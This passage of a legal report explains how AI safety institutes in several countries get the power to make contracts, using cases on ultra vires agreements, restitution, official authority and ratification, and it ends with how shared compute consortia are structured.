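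British grants for AI research carry a similar risk. DSIT said it made its grants under statute, and the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets ministers pay for scientific research. If a minister used that power to subsidise a developer's new office as a diplomatic favour, labelling the payment as research funding would not make it lawful.

A second limit comes from Parliament's control of money. The House of Lords Constitution Committee explained that a government department needs legal authority both to act and to spend, and the common law can supply only the first. Under a 1932 concordat between the Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, a department should have a specific statute for a service that continues year after year, and not rely solely on Parliament's annual vote of money.

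The Treasury's guidance, *Managing Public Money*, makes exceptions to the concordat, chiefly for ordinary running costs and for services that are cheap or last no more than two years. UK AISI began work in 2023 and has a budget many times larger than the American centre's, so it does not qualify as cheap or temporary. Its staff costs and purchases may count as running costs, and the 1965 Act can support its research. This legal basis weakens as the institute spends more on things other than research and administration. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Straits Times, October 2026) reported that the government planned to invest a further £120 million in the institute.

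The concordat is an understanding between the Treasury and a committee of MPs, so a company probably could not use a breach of it to escape a contract. The pressure to follow it falls on the department's most senior official, who is personally accountable to Parliament for the money. This helps explain why departments have so many internal approvals. At DSIT, the commercial team had to approve any deal between £10,000 and £10 million, and a board examined larger ones. The Treasury had to approve project spending of £300 million or more, and any novel or contentious proposal, even one that cost nothing. An unusual testing agreement could count as novel or contentious, particularly if the government promised to compensate a developer if its model were stolen.

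A third limit concerns promises about future policy. During the First World War, British officials assured the Swedish owners of the steamship *Amphitrite* that the ship could leave Britain if at least 60% of its cargo was approved goods. Officials kept the promise on one voyage but refused to let the ship leave on the next. The owners sued for damages and lost. Mr Justice Rowlatt held in 1921 that the government can bind itself through a commercial contract, but cannot by contract "hamper its freedom of action in matters which concern the welfare of the State".

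The scope of the *Amphitrite* rule is uncertain. Rowlatt also thought that the officials had only expressed an intention, so he did not need a wider rule to decide the case. Mr Justice Denning said in 1949 that the government could use the defence only within narrow limits. A court would almost certainly hold the Crown to a contract for renting processors, whatever ministers later thought of AI. It would be much less likely to enforce a promise to a developer that the government would never warn the public about a dangerous model. Promises to keep a test result secret fall between these two cases, because they have a commercial purpose but could also prevent ministers from responding to an emergency.

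The power to contract does not include the power to compel. Lord Sumption wrote that the Home Secretary could not adopt coercive measures or infringe other people's legal rights without specific statutory authority. The sponsorship scheme was lawful partly because colleges did not have to join it. UK AISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary.

This became a practical problem in September 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited talks with the US rather than any legal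 right. He also announced plans for stronger protections. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans included no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers.

### Why Australia needs a statute more often

Ron Williams brought the Australian case because he objected to chaplains in state schools. The federal government, known as the Commonwealth, paid Scripture Union Queensland, a Christian organisation, to provide a chaplain at his children's primary school. No statute authorised the programme. The Commonwealth argued that its contract and an appropriation were enough, partly because it had the same capacity to contract as any other legal person.

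In *Williams v Commonwealth* (2012), a majority of the High Court of Australia held that the Commonwealth's capacity to make contracts did not give it the constitutional power to make the contract in dispute. The appropriation did not supply that power either, because in Australia an appropriation lets the government withdraw public money but does not authorise what the government spends it on. The judges also rejected the argument that the executive may spend on any subject on which the federal Parliament could legislate. Such a power would have let ministers bypass Parliament, including the Senate, where each state has equal representation.

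The Constitution Committee in London cited *Williams* in a footnote to its criticism of the Ram doctrine, where it drew the same contrast between private and public money. But much of the High Court's reasoning depended on Australia's written constitution, which divides power between the Commonwealth and the states, so a British court could not simply copy it.

Within days of the decision, the Australian Parliament passed a law that lets the Commonwealth make payments and agreements under programmes listed in regulations. Hundreds of programmes, including school chaplaincy, went on the list. Williams sued again, and in 2014 the High Court held that the new law could not authorise the chaplaincy programme. The federal Parliament can legislate only on certain subjects, and the judges did not accept that chaplaincy fell within benefits to students, the subject the Commonwealth mainly relied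 on. A listed programme must therefore also relate to a subject that the constitution gives to the federal Parliament.

The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has no founding statute. It can still operate under *Williams*, because the High Court left the Commonwealth free to make the contracts that its departments need for their ordinary administration. These should cover the institute's staff, offices and testing software. The department's secretary, its most senior official, can sign for the Commonwealth or authorise others to do so under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013.

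Paying others to carry out a programme is riskier. Suppose the institute wanted to give five universities A$2 million each to study how AI systems deceive their users. In Britain the universities' lawyers would check whether a statute prevented the grant, whereas in Australia they would look for a law that permitted it, probably an entry on the list, and for a constitutional subject that supported that entry. That subject might be communications services, since people use most AI systems through the internet, or trading corporations, but neither is certain to cover research on an unreleased model.

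A non-binding memorandum with a developer raises few of these problems because the Commonwealth promises no money and takes on no legal duty, but a five-year commitment to pay a compute consortium raises nearly all of them.

### Canada

Canadian courts have stayed closer to the British view. In *Verreault* (1975), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a Quebec minister's contract to build a home for the elderly, although no statute specifically authorised it. The court treated the minister as an agent of the Crown with power to contract unless a statute restricted it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, so its contracts are the Crown's, and the minister or an authorised official can sign them.

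In Canada, unlike in Britain, the federal Financial Administration Act adds a term to every government contract that makes payment depend on Parliament having appropriated the funds for that year, even if the parties did not write one in. Part of the institute's research programme runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity with its own legal personality, so a university that receives a grant from CIFAR may have no agreement with the government. In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments renewed a partnership that covers both institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

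### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, like UK AISI, has no legal personality of its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision in January 2024 and placed it in the Commission's digital policy department. Under the EU's treaties the legal person is the Union, which the Commission generally represents. If the AI Office hires a company to test a model for cyber-attack abilities, the contract is between that company and the Union, and a Commission official with delegated authority signs it.

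Unlike the Crown, the Union has only the powers that the member states have given it in the treaties, a rule known as the principle of conferral. The reasoning of the Ram memorandum could not apply to the Commission, whose lawyers have to find a power before it acts. Being a legal person does not supply that power, which is similar to the position in *Williams*.

The resemblance extends to spending. In the 1990s the Commission funded projects against poverty and social exclusion, although the member states' governments had not agreed to the programme it had proposed. The United Kingdom, then a member, sued, and the European Court of Justice held in 1998 that a significant EU spending programme needs a legislative act as well as money in the budget. The court left existing payments and commitments in force to avoid harming organisations that had relied on the Commission. The EU's financial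 rules still require a legislative act, with exceptions such as pilot projects and administrative costs.

The EU's AI Office can fairly easily show a legal basis for its contracts. The AI Act gives the Commission tasks concerning general-purpose models, including evaluating them and compelling access if necessary, and the Commission has entrusted that work to the Office. A separate programme, Digital Europe, funds testing facilities and other AI projects. The Office would find it much harder to justify supporting work outside these laws, such as testing purely military systems, which the AI Act excludes.

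### Institutes inside other organisations

South Korea, Japan and Singapore put their institutes inside organisations that are legal persons separate from the state. This affects both the power to sign contracts and whom a developer can sue. A developer that contracts with a research institute or a university normally has a claim only against that organisation, whereas a contract with the Crown gives it a claim against the government. A ministry is not liable merely because it funds the organisation.

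Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which Korean law treats as a corporation and which operates under a statute on state-funded science institutes. At first the AI institute had no statute of its own and relied on ETRI's general permission to do research. The AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and sets out its tasks, such as analysing risks and studying evaluation methods. Britain, Australia and Canada have no statute that mentions their institutes.

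Under the Basic Act, the science ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order companies to correct them, while the institute provides expertise and is not a regulator. The Act did not make the institute a separate legal person, so a company that wants a binding agreement should still expect to contract with ETRI. If the minister signed instead, the contract would be with the state.

Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an incorporated administrative agency, which is a type of public corporation that carries out government work outside the ministries. A statute on information processing defines the IPA's tasks, and the Japanese Civil Code limits a corporation's rights and duties to the purposes set out in its governing law and rules. The IPA is therefore in the position Ram described for statutory corporations, and its lawyers have to find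 legal permission for any agreement it signs.

Computer security is a large part of the IPA's work, so an agreement to develop tests for AI-assisted hacking fits its purposes well. A laboratory experiment on whether a chatbot helps novices grow a virus would fit less well, though institutes elsewhere treat biological risk as a central concern. The IPA could probably still take part if it supplied the software and another body ran the laboratory.

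Singapore's institute has the host with the broadest power to contract. The Digital Trust Centre, which serves as the institute, belongs to Nanyang Technological University, a public university that has operated as a not-for-profit company since 2006. Singapore's company law gives companies full capacity to carry on any activity, subject to their own constitutions and other laws. MacKenzie describes a similar position in Britain, where reforms and careful drafting have removed most of the old limits on what corporations may do. The centre is part of the university, so the university signs its contracts.

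A university can sign research agreements quickly, using forms that companies already know, but it cannot bind Singapore's government. A developer that wants a promise about how ministers will use its test results has to get it from a ministry.

The table sets out the position of each body as of October 2026.

| Institute | Host | Legal basis for its agreements | Who signs | Can it compel access to a model? |
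|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | The Crown's common-law power to contract, with money from Parliament | A minister or authorised official, for the Crown | No |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive power for ordinary administration; usually a statute for other spending | The department's secretary or an authorised official; a minister for the memorandum with Britain | No |
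| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | The Crown's common-law power to contract, subject to financial legislation | The minister or an authorised official, for the Crown | No |
| European Union | European Commission | The EU treaties, the AI Act and the EU's financial rules | A Commission official with delegated authority, for the Union | Yes, using the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
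| South Korea | ETRI | The statute on state-funded research institutes; the AI Basic Act for the institute's tasks | Normally ETRI | No; the science ministry can investigate suspected breaches |
| Japan | IPA | The statute that defines the IPA's tasks | The IPA | No |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | The university's capacity as a company | The university | No |

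## What happens when a public body signs an agreement beyond its powers?

In England, a contract that a public body had no power to make is usually void, so neither side can enforce it. In the United States, disputes are more often about whether the official who signed had authority, and a company that relied on an official without it usually loses. In both countries the company may recover some of what it handed over, but not the profit it expected. None of the leading cases involved an AI institute, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from cases about railway companies, local councils, wheat farmers and a retired welder.

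### How the rule began

The English rule began with private companies. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company had registered a list of purposes, chiefly making and selling railway carriages. Its directors agreed to finance a railway in Belgium that a contractor named Riche was to build. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the contract was void because financing a railway was not one of the company's purposes. Riche argued that the shareholders had approved the deal, but the judges said even unanimous approval could not make it valid, because the company had no power to approve a contract it had no power to make.

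The House of Lords softened the rule in 1880. The Great Eastern Railway, which took its powers from Acts of Parliament, had agreed to supply a neighbouring line with locomotives and carriages, and the Attorney General asked the courts to block the agreement. The judges upheld it. Lord Selborne reasoned that a company may do whatever is fairly incidental to its purposes unless Parliament has forbidden it.

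Most of this law no longer applies to companies. Under the Companies Act 2006, nobody can challenge a company's contract on the ground that its constitution did not allow it, so Riche would probably win today. Bodies created by statute are still under the older rule, because their limits protect taxpayers and Parliament's control of spending. For local councils, Parliament wrote Lord Selborne's idea into section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council do anything that helps it carry out its functions or is incidental to them.

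### Hammersmith's interest-rate swaps

In an interest-rate swap, two parties agree to pay each other interest on the same imaginary loan, one at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that follows the market. Suppose a council agrees with a bank to pay the market rate on £10 million and receive a fixed 10%. The council gains £200,000 a year if the market rate falls to 8% and loses £300,000 a year if it rises to 13%.

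Many companies use swaps to make their interest payments more predictable, but the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham used them to bet on interest rates. It entered into nearly 600 swaps and similar contracts between 1987 and 1989, according to *Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018). Between April 1987 and July 1988, the imaginary loans used to calculate payments under its contracts grew from £135 million to more than £3.7 billion, over nine times the council's actual debt.

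The district auditor, who examined the council's accounts, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful. The council supported the auditor, and some of the banks joined the case to defend the contracts. They conceded that the swaps from the busiest period, April 1987 to July 1988, were unlawful, but argued that some later ones might be valid. The first court held that all the swaps were unlawful, but the Court of Appeal thought that some might be incidental to the council's functions.

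In the House of Lords' *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), Lord Templeman wrote that a council "is not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. The judges held that all the swaps were unlawful because Schedule 13 of the Local Government Act 1972 already set out in detail how councils could borrow, which was inconsistent with an incidental power to enter into swaps, as Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC* summarises. The banks had a reasonable argument for an implied power, since a council could lawfully choose between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate loan, and a swap would let it change that choice later. However, the council was not borrowing through the swaps. It hoped to make a profit that it could put towards its interest bill, though nothing obliged it to use the money that way.

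Later in 1991 the House of Lords applied section 111 just as narrowly to the London borough of Richmond, which had charged property developers for advice before they applied for planning permission. Local Government Lawyer explained that giving the advice was incidental to the council's planning work, but charging for it was only "incidental to the incidental", so section 111 did not authorise the charge.

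The swaps ruling affected many councils besides Hammersmith. According to figures given to a judge in the High Court, about 130 local authorities had entered into swaps between 1981 and 1989. British interest rates roughly doubled between spring 1988 and autumn 1989, so councils that had bet on a fall owed the banks large sums. After the ruling, the banks could not collect, but a bank that had offset its risk with a second swap with another bank still had to honour that one.

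The council's ordinary loans, £390 million in March 1989, were unaffected. On the day of the judgment a minister, Baroness Blatch, told the UK Parliament (1991) that anyone lending to a council was entitled to repayment and did not have to ask whether the council had the power to borrow. Parliament had protected lenders by statute, but not the other party to a swap.

### Allerdale's guarantee

Allerdale Borough Council, in north-west England, wanted to build a leisure pool at the old railway station in Keswick, but central government restricted how much councils could borrow and spend on buildings. According to the Law Gazette, the council's financial advisers, CIPFA Services, recommended a scheme that avoided the restrictions. The council would set up a company, which would borrow the money to build the pool and time-share holiday homes. Sales of the time-shares would repay the bank, and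 the council would guarantee the loan. A senior barrister, Gerald Moriarty QC, advised that the council had the power to do this.

Credit Suisse agreed to lend the company £6 million (£4.5 million for the project and £1.5 million for interest), and the council signed the guarantee in May 1986. The time-shares sold badly. The company went into liquidation in November 1990, according to *Roger Pearson previews an important test for local authority loan guarantees*. The bank then claimed £5,233,312.85 from the council, which replied that it had never had the power to sign the guarantee.

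The High Court agreed with the council in 1994, and so did the Court of Appeal in May 1996. *Council scheme was unlawful* (Magrath, 1996) sets out Lord Justice Neill's reasons. The bank relied partly on a statute that let councils provide recreational facilities, including "assistance of any kind". Neill read this as assistance for the people who use a pool, not for a company that builds one. The bank also relied on section 111. But Parliament had already given councils a limited power to borrow money for pools themselves, and Neill held that they could not use an implied power to avoid those limits.

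In the High Court, Mr Justice Colman had also rejected the objection that a council should not benefit from its own unlawful act. The courts had earlier allowed a council tenant to refuse a rent increase that the council had no power to impose. Colman reasoned that a void contract is void for both sides, so the council could rely on its lack of power just as the tenant had. It made no difference that the bank had not known of the problem. Moriarty's advice did not help the bank either, though it may have shown that the council had acted reasonably.

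Credit Suisse bore the loss because it had lent the money to the company and could not ask the council to return a loan the council had never received. The bank also lost a similar case against Waltham Forest, a London borough that had guaranteed a company's debts to house homeless people. The High Court had ordered that council to pay £4,463,420.84, as the Law Gazette reported, but the Court of Appeal held that the housing legislation did not allow the guarantee.

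It is less clear whether a contract is also invalid when a council has the power to sign it but makes a bad decision. Colman thought that an irrational decision was no more valid than one outside the council's powers. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Hobhouse took a narrower view. He treated a contract beyond the body's capacity as a "legal nullity", in the words of the case summary *Credit Suisse v Allerdale Borough Council*. For other errors, he emphasised that a court reviewing the decision has a wide discretion and can consider the effect on third parties. In 2012 the Court of Appeal leaned towards Hobhouse's view when Cornwall Council tried to escape leases because it had agreed to pay too much rent. A supplier that sells an institute overpriced computing time should therefore be safer than one that sells it something it had no power to buy.

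### What the other side can recover

When a contract is void, the law of restitution can make each side return any money it had no right to receive. In June 1987 Westdeutsche Landesbank, a German bank, paid the London borough of Islington £2.5 million at the start of a swap. In return, the bank paid a lower fixed rate than it otherwise would have. The arrangement amounted to a loan, and it attracted councils because it avoided controls on their finances. Islington made four payments to the bank, totalling £1,354,474.07, and stopped when the courts began to question swaps.

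The lower courts ordered Islington to repay the difference, £1,145,525.93. When the case reached the House of Lords as *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), the council disputed only the interest. Lord Goff wrote that the basic task was simple because the case involved only money. In his view, each side should return what it had received, or the side that had received more should pay the balance.

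The parties disputed whether the bank should receive simple or compound interest. At an illustrative rate of 10% a year, simple interest on the balance would come to about £687,000 after six years, and compound interest, added every six months, to about £912,000. The bank argued that Islington had held its money on trust, which would have allowed the courts to award compound interest. The majority rejected this and awarded only simple interest, as *Simple interest only?* describes. Lord Goff would have allowed compound interest, but he too saw no good reason for a trust. A trust would have put the bank ahead of other creditors if the council had become insolvent, although the bank had taken the same commercial risk as they had.

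Later cases made recovery easier. In 1998 the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Guinness Mahon and Co Ltd v Kensington and Chelsea London Borough Council* that a party could reclaim all the money it had paid. The same year, the House of Lords decided that Kleinwort Benson could reclaim money it had paid to councils in the mistaken belief that their swaps were valid (listed among the later cases in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council*). Before then, English courts had generally refused to return money paid because of a mistake about the law. Euromoney's *When even judges don’t understand the law* concluded that the banks had in a sense had a lucky escape.

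The problem has since spread to other countries. Norwegian local authorities lost about £26.7 million on swaps that the Court of Appeal in London held to be void, according to vLex's *If A Lender Lends Money Under A Contract Which Subsequently Is Found*. The authorities had invested the bank's money and lost much of it, but the court held that the bank could claim repayment. The parties had chosen English law for the contracts, but the authorities' power to sign them depended on Norwegian law. Similarly, if a Japanese and a British institute signed a joint agreement under English law, each would need the power to sign under its own country's law.

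Restitution is harder when the benefit is not money. Suppose a developer lends an institute its engineers and a thousand processors for three months under a void agreement. The institute can return the processors, but a court would have to decide what three months of their use and the engineers' work were worth. The developer would not recover the profit it expected from a second year of the project.

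Human rights law may sometimes protect a party that relied on an invalid promise. Mr Stretch leased land from an English council and invested substantially in it, partly because the lease gave him an option to renew. The council later refused to renew, saying it had never had the power to offer the option. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights held that the refusal violated his property rights. A company that had built a data centre on a public body's land could make a similar argument, but one that had only signed a testing agreement would have no comparable property.

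### How Parliament responded

The Allerdale decision worried banks that were about to finance schools and other public buildings, and Parliament passed the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997. The Act lets a council certify that it has the power to make a contract for services or facilities, generally one that will last at least five years. The supplier can then enforce the contract in an ordinary lawsuit even if the council was wrong. An auditor or a person bringing a public-law challenge can still ask a court to set the contract aside. If it does, the supplier receives the compensation the parties agreed in advance or, if they agreed none, damages as though the council had broken a valid contract.

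The Localism Act 2011 went further by giving English councils the power to do anything that individuals generally may do. Officials had long claimed a similar power for ministers under the Ram doctrine, but Parliament enacted this one. The power does not override restrictions in earlier statutes, so if a council used it to get around a borrowing limit, a court could still hold the agreement void, as happened to Allerdale's guarantee.

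Parliament has also replaced the borrowing code that the swaps case depended on. In *Interest rate swaps*, Waller and Dorling discussed a swap that Plymouth City Council had recently entered into despite the 1991 ruling.

An AI institute could not use either Act because both are for local authorities. If Parliament turned UK AISI into a separate statutory body, its partners could get a certificate only if the new statute provided for one.

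### Which bodies the English cases reach

The Hammersmith and Allerdale cases are about bodies that have only the powers a statute gives them. They would be directly relevant if a statutory body such as UK Research and Innovation agreed to pay for a test cluster, although a broadly worded statute would make the agreement less likely to exceed its powers. Australia's limits on executive power come from constitutional law and the EU's come from treaty law, so the English cases do not decide disputes there.

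British ministries can rely on the Crown's common-law power to contract, so the two cases do not apply to them in the same way, and a company that signs with UK AISI faces much less risk that its contract will be void for lack of capacity. If a statute has displaced that power, as in the Pergau Dam case, the effect on a contract already signed is less certain. The restitution cases do apply to ministries, because their reasoning depends on the contract being void, not on who signed it.

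When a ministry signs an agreement, the greater risk is that its official lacked the authority to sign. In *Attorney-General for Ceylon v Silva* (1953), a customs official auctioned steel plates that belonged to the military, and the buyer sued when the government would not deliver them. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Ceylon, held that the official had no authority to sell the plates and could not give himself that authority by claiming to have it. A ministry can still be bound if someone with real authority led the other party to believe that the official could sign.

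### The US rule on actual authority

American courts are stricter about whether the signer had authority. In March 1945 the Merrills, who farmed in Idaho, applied for federal insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee, which acted as the insurer's agent, that 400 of the acres had been sown with winter wheat and were being reseeded. The committee assured them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation refused to pay for the reseeded acres because its regulations excluded such land.

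The Merrills won in the Idaho courts but lost five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Federal Crop Ins. Corp v. Merrill*, 1947). Justice Frankfurter accepted that they had reasonably believed the crop was insured and that a private insurer would probably have had to pay. He held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, even if the agent does not know it. The regulation was in the Federal Register, so the law presumed that the Merrills knew about it.

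Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Federal Register, since anyone who read all of it would have no time to plant crops. The majority had quoted a saying that people must "turn square corners" when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw no reason why the government should not have to do the same. His argument is weaker for a large AI developer, which can afford lawyers to read the Federal Register, than it was for the Merrills. A small non-profit that joins a testing project is closer to the Merrills' position.

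The U.S. Supreme Court was equally strict about mistaken official advice in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension for poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist described a rule that Congress had replaced in 1982 and gave him an outdated form. Richmond worked overtime, earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

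He argued estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. The Court rejected the claim because the US Constitution's Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only when Congress has authorised it by law. Otherwise, officials could commit public money against Congress's wishes by giving wrong advice.

The justices did not decide whether estoppel against the government could ever succeed in a case that was not about money. Suppose an official at the US centre promises a developer, without authority, that the centre will never publish a test result. The developer is not seeking money from the Treasury, so the Appropriations Clause does not defeat its claim. Its chances would still be poor because, as the Court noted, it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

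Both rulings apply directly to the US centre. *Merrill* involved a government-owned corporation, but Frankfurter's reasoning also covered ordinary agencies, and the Richmond case involved one. A company can still argue that authority was implied, for example because the official could not have done the assigned job without making the agreement. Asking in writing who may sign is safer, and at NIST that usually means going through the Technology Partnerships Office or, for a purchase, a contracting officer.

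### Approving an unauthorised deal afterwards

A US agency can sometimes make an unauthorised contract binding by approving it afterwards, which Ashbury's shareholders could not do for their company's contract. Ratification means that an official with the necessary authority approves a commitment that someone else made without it. *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services, defines an unauthorised commitment as an agreement that is not binding "solely because" the official who made it lacked authority. Ratification therefore cannot help if the agency itself had no power to make the deal.

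An agency can ratify an unauthorized commitment only if seven conditions are met. The government must have received a benefit or be due to receive one, and the ratifying official must have the power to enter into contracts. The contract must be one that a contracting officer could properly have made. A contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable and recommend payment, normally with a lawyer's agreement. Money must be available now and must have been available when the commitment was made. The ratification must also comply with the agency's own rules.

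An agency cannot ratify a deal that it lacked the funds for when the official made it. Agencies must also try to prevent unauthorised commitments, so a supplier should not assume that ratification is routine. The FAR governs purchases, not CRADAs or the memoranda that developers sign. An official with authority over such an agreement might still ratify it under general legal principles, but the developer would have no list of conditions to cite.

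The ratification rule's number may soon change. The government has moved the rule to section 1.405 in an overhaul of the FAR, according to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The FAR Council proposed formal rules for the overhaul on 23 June 2026, including the part that contains this section, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

Without ratification, a supplier may still recover the value of what the government accepted. In a 1986 case over a flawed contract for computers that Amdahl had supplied to the Treasury Department, a federal appeals court held that the government should pay for goods it had accepted even if the contract was unenforceable. This remedy is narrower than English restitution, because federal courts generally can't hear claims against the government for unjust enrichment alone. The supplier needs something close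 to a real agreement, and the government must have actually received a benefit.

### Court review of agency action

All these cases were disputes between the government and another party over an agreement or a payment. An outsider might instead ask a court to stop an agency from acting beyond its powers. American lawyers also call this an ultra vires claim, but it follows different rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *NRC v. Texas* (2025) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's license for a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, away from any reactor. The state of Texas and Fasken, a landowning business, argued that the Commission had no power to license such a site. A statute allows the parties to a licensing proceeding to challenge the result in court, but neither challenger had become a party. They argued that they could bring an ultra vires claim anyway.

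The Court refused. An ultra vires claim of this kind succeeds only if an agency has acted entirely outside its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute, and it is unavailable if another statute gives the challenger an adequate way to go to court. The Court noted that such claims rarely succeed. It did not decide whether the Commission had the power to issue the licence.

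The ruling makes it harder to challenge the US centre directly. Z.ai, for instance, might object that Congress never gave NIST the power to publish comparisons of Chinese and American models. That is an ordinary disagreement about the scope of a statute, and no specific provision forbids the comparisons, so an ultra vires claim would very probably fail. Z.ai could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but it would have to show that the report was a final agency action and had harmed it. A report that changes nobody's legal rights may not count as a final agency action.

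The decision does not help a company seeking payment under an unauthorised contract, and it does not stop the government from arguing in its defence that its official lacked authority.

### A guarantee for a test cluster

Suppose a start-up agrees to run a cluster of processors on which an institute will test AI models. A leasing company will supply the processors for £3 million a year for three years. It doubts that the start-up will last that long, so the institute's deputy director signs a guarantee of the rent. The start-up collapses after one year, owing two months' rent, or £500,000. The leasing company takes back its processors and leases them to a new customer at a lower price, which leaves it £2 million short over the remaining two years. It asks the institute for £2.5 million.

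If the institute is UK AISI, the claim is against the Crown, which has the capacity to give a guarantee. The government would therefore have to argue that the deputy director lacked authority, perhaps because the Treasury had not approved such an unusual promise. The leasing company would reply that the department had put the deputy director in charge of the project and let its staff negotiate the guarantee. The company might win, in which case it could recover the full £2.5 million. But deputy directors do not normally guarantee other firms' debts, so the company would have been wise to ask the department for written confirmation before delivering the processors.

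The result could be very different if Parliament had made the institute a separate body with statutory powers to test models and buy equipment. The leasing company would cite the Great Eastern case and argue that securing a test cluster is incidental to testing. The institute would cite Allerdale, and its case would be strongest if the statute limited its borrowing, because the guarantee would then look like a way around the limit. If the guarantee was void, the leasing company would probably recover nothing from the institute. The institute used the processors, but under its own agreement with the start-up, and it may already have paid for that use. If the institute had rented the processors directly under a void contract, it would normally have owed a reasonable price for the time it used them.

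At the US centre, the deputy director's signature would almost certainly not bind the government unless he or she had authority to make contracts. NIST would also find the guarantee hard to ratify, because a contracting officer could hardly have made it properly. Its cost was uncertain, and it exposed NIST to bills for years that Congress had not yet funded. The leasing company would be left with a claim against the insolvent start-up.

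The leasing company would have a better chance of being paid if the deputy director had ordered two months of computing time from it without permission. NIST would have received a benefit, a contracting officer could have placed the same order, and the bill would have been a known sum. NIST could ratify the order and pay if it had money available at the time and the price was fair.

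## How are shared testing and compute consortia set up, and what may a public body join?

An institute that needs processors can share a cluster with universities, companies or other governments. Institutes and developers can pool testing work in the same way. A consortium's legal form affects who votes, who owns the machines and whom an unpaid supplier can sue. It also affects whether a public body may join, because a body with the power to rent processors may lack the power to set up a company.

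### Agreements with no separate body

The NIST AI Consortium consists only of agreements, which NIST made by inviting applications and signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with each organisation it accepted. In 2023 NIST planned to stop taking applications once it had chosen the participants, according to the Federal Register notice. It now accepts them at any time and reviews them at regular intervals. Applicants must describe the role they could play and what they would contribute, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST chooses among complete applications in the order they arrive, so existing members cannot vote to keep out a rival.

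NIST has the final decision on the consortium's work under the CRADA, so members do not vote on it. The consortium owns no machines, and each member keeps its own. The consortium is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. If a task group needs laboratory work, one member has to order it in its own name, and the laboratory can claim payment only from that member.

This form suits members who want to exchange knowledge and test methods, but it works poorly for a supercomputer because someone has to own the machine, employ its operators and pay for its electricity.

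### A non-profit company

New York chose a non-profit corporation for Empire AI, a computing centre for researchers in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the legislature funded it in that year's budget. Its founding members were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation, a private charity that funds science. The computers are at the University at Buffalo, a state campus.

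Under New York law, a board of directors manages a non-profit corporation, and the corporation's founding documents determine how members choose the directors. At Empire AI, the member institutions have representatives on the board, so a public university can vote alongside a private one. The corporation can own processors, hire staff and appear in court in its own name. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. If Empire AI failed to pay for processors, the supplier could normally claim against the corporation but not against a member such as Columbia.

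A cautious supplier might therefore ask one of the universities for a guarantee. A public university would need the legal power to give one, which Allerdale's council lacked.

Universities can also share a building instead of a supercomputer. In *Brown joins collaborative computing center to meet growing data demands, expand research* (2026), Brown University announced an agreement to place research computing in the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center's data centre, which other universities already use. Members of such a centre can share the costs of power and cooling while each owning their processors, so a member that leaves can take its machines with it.

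New Jersey has given a private firm a larger role. Eight universities and the state's county colleges will share a supercomputer hosted and run by SHI International, an IT company that is also investing in the project, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Launches NJ Supercomputer Initiative to Drive Innovation* (2026). The state contributes through its existing Economic Development Authority, using money the legislature had already appropriated, so it did not have to create a new public body. The universities' control over the machine will depend heavily on their contract terms with SHI.

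### A body created by regulation

EuroHPC gets its legal personality from an EU regulation. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, set up EuroHPC in 2018 and replaced the founding regulation in 2021. EuroHPC's members are the European Union, the participating states and several industry associations. Some participating states are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, which joined in 2024 for the research part of the programme.

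A governing board makes the main decisions, with the Union holding half the votes and the participating states sharing the other half. The states have equal votes on general administration, but when the board decides on a particular supercomputer, each state's vote depends on how much it contributes to that machine. If Finland contributed €30 million to a machine and Estonia contributed €10 million, Finland would have 37.5% of the votes on it, Estonia 12.5% and the Union 50%. Industry associations advise on research and infrastructure, but companies cannot outvote governments on which machines to buy.

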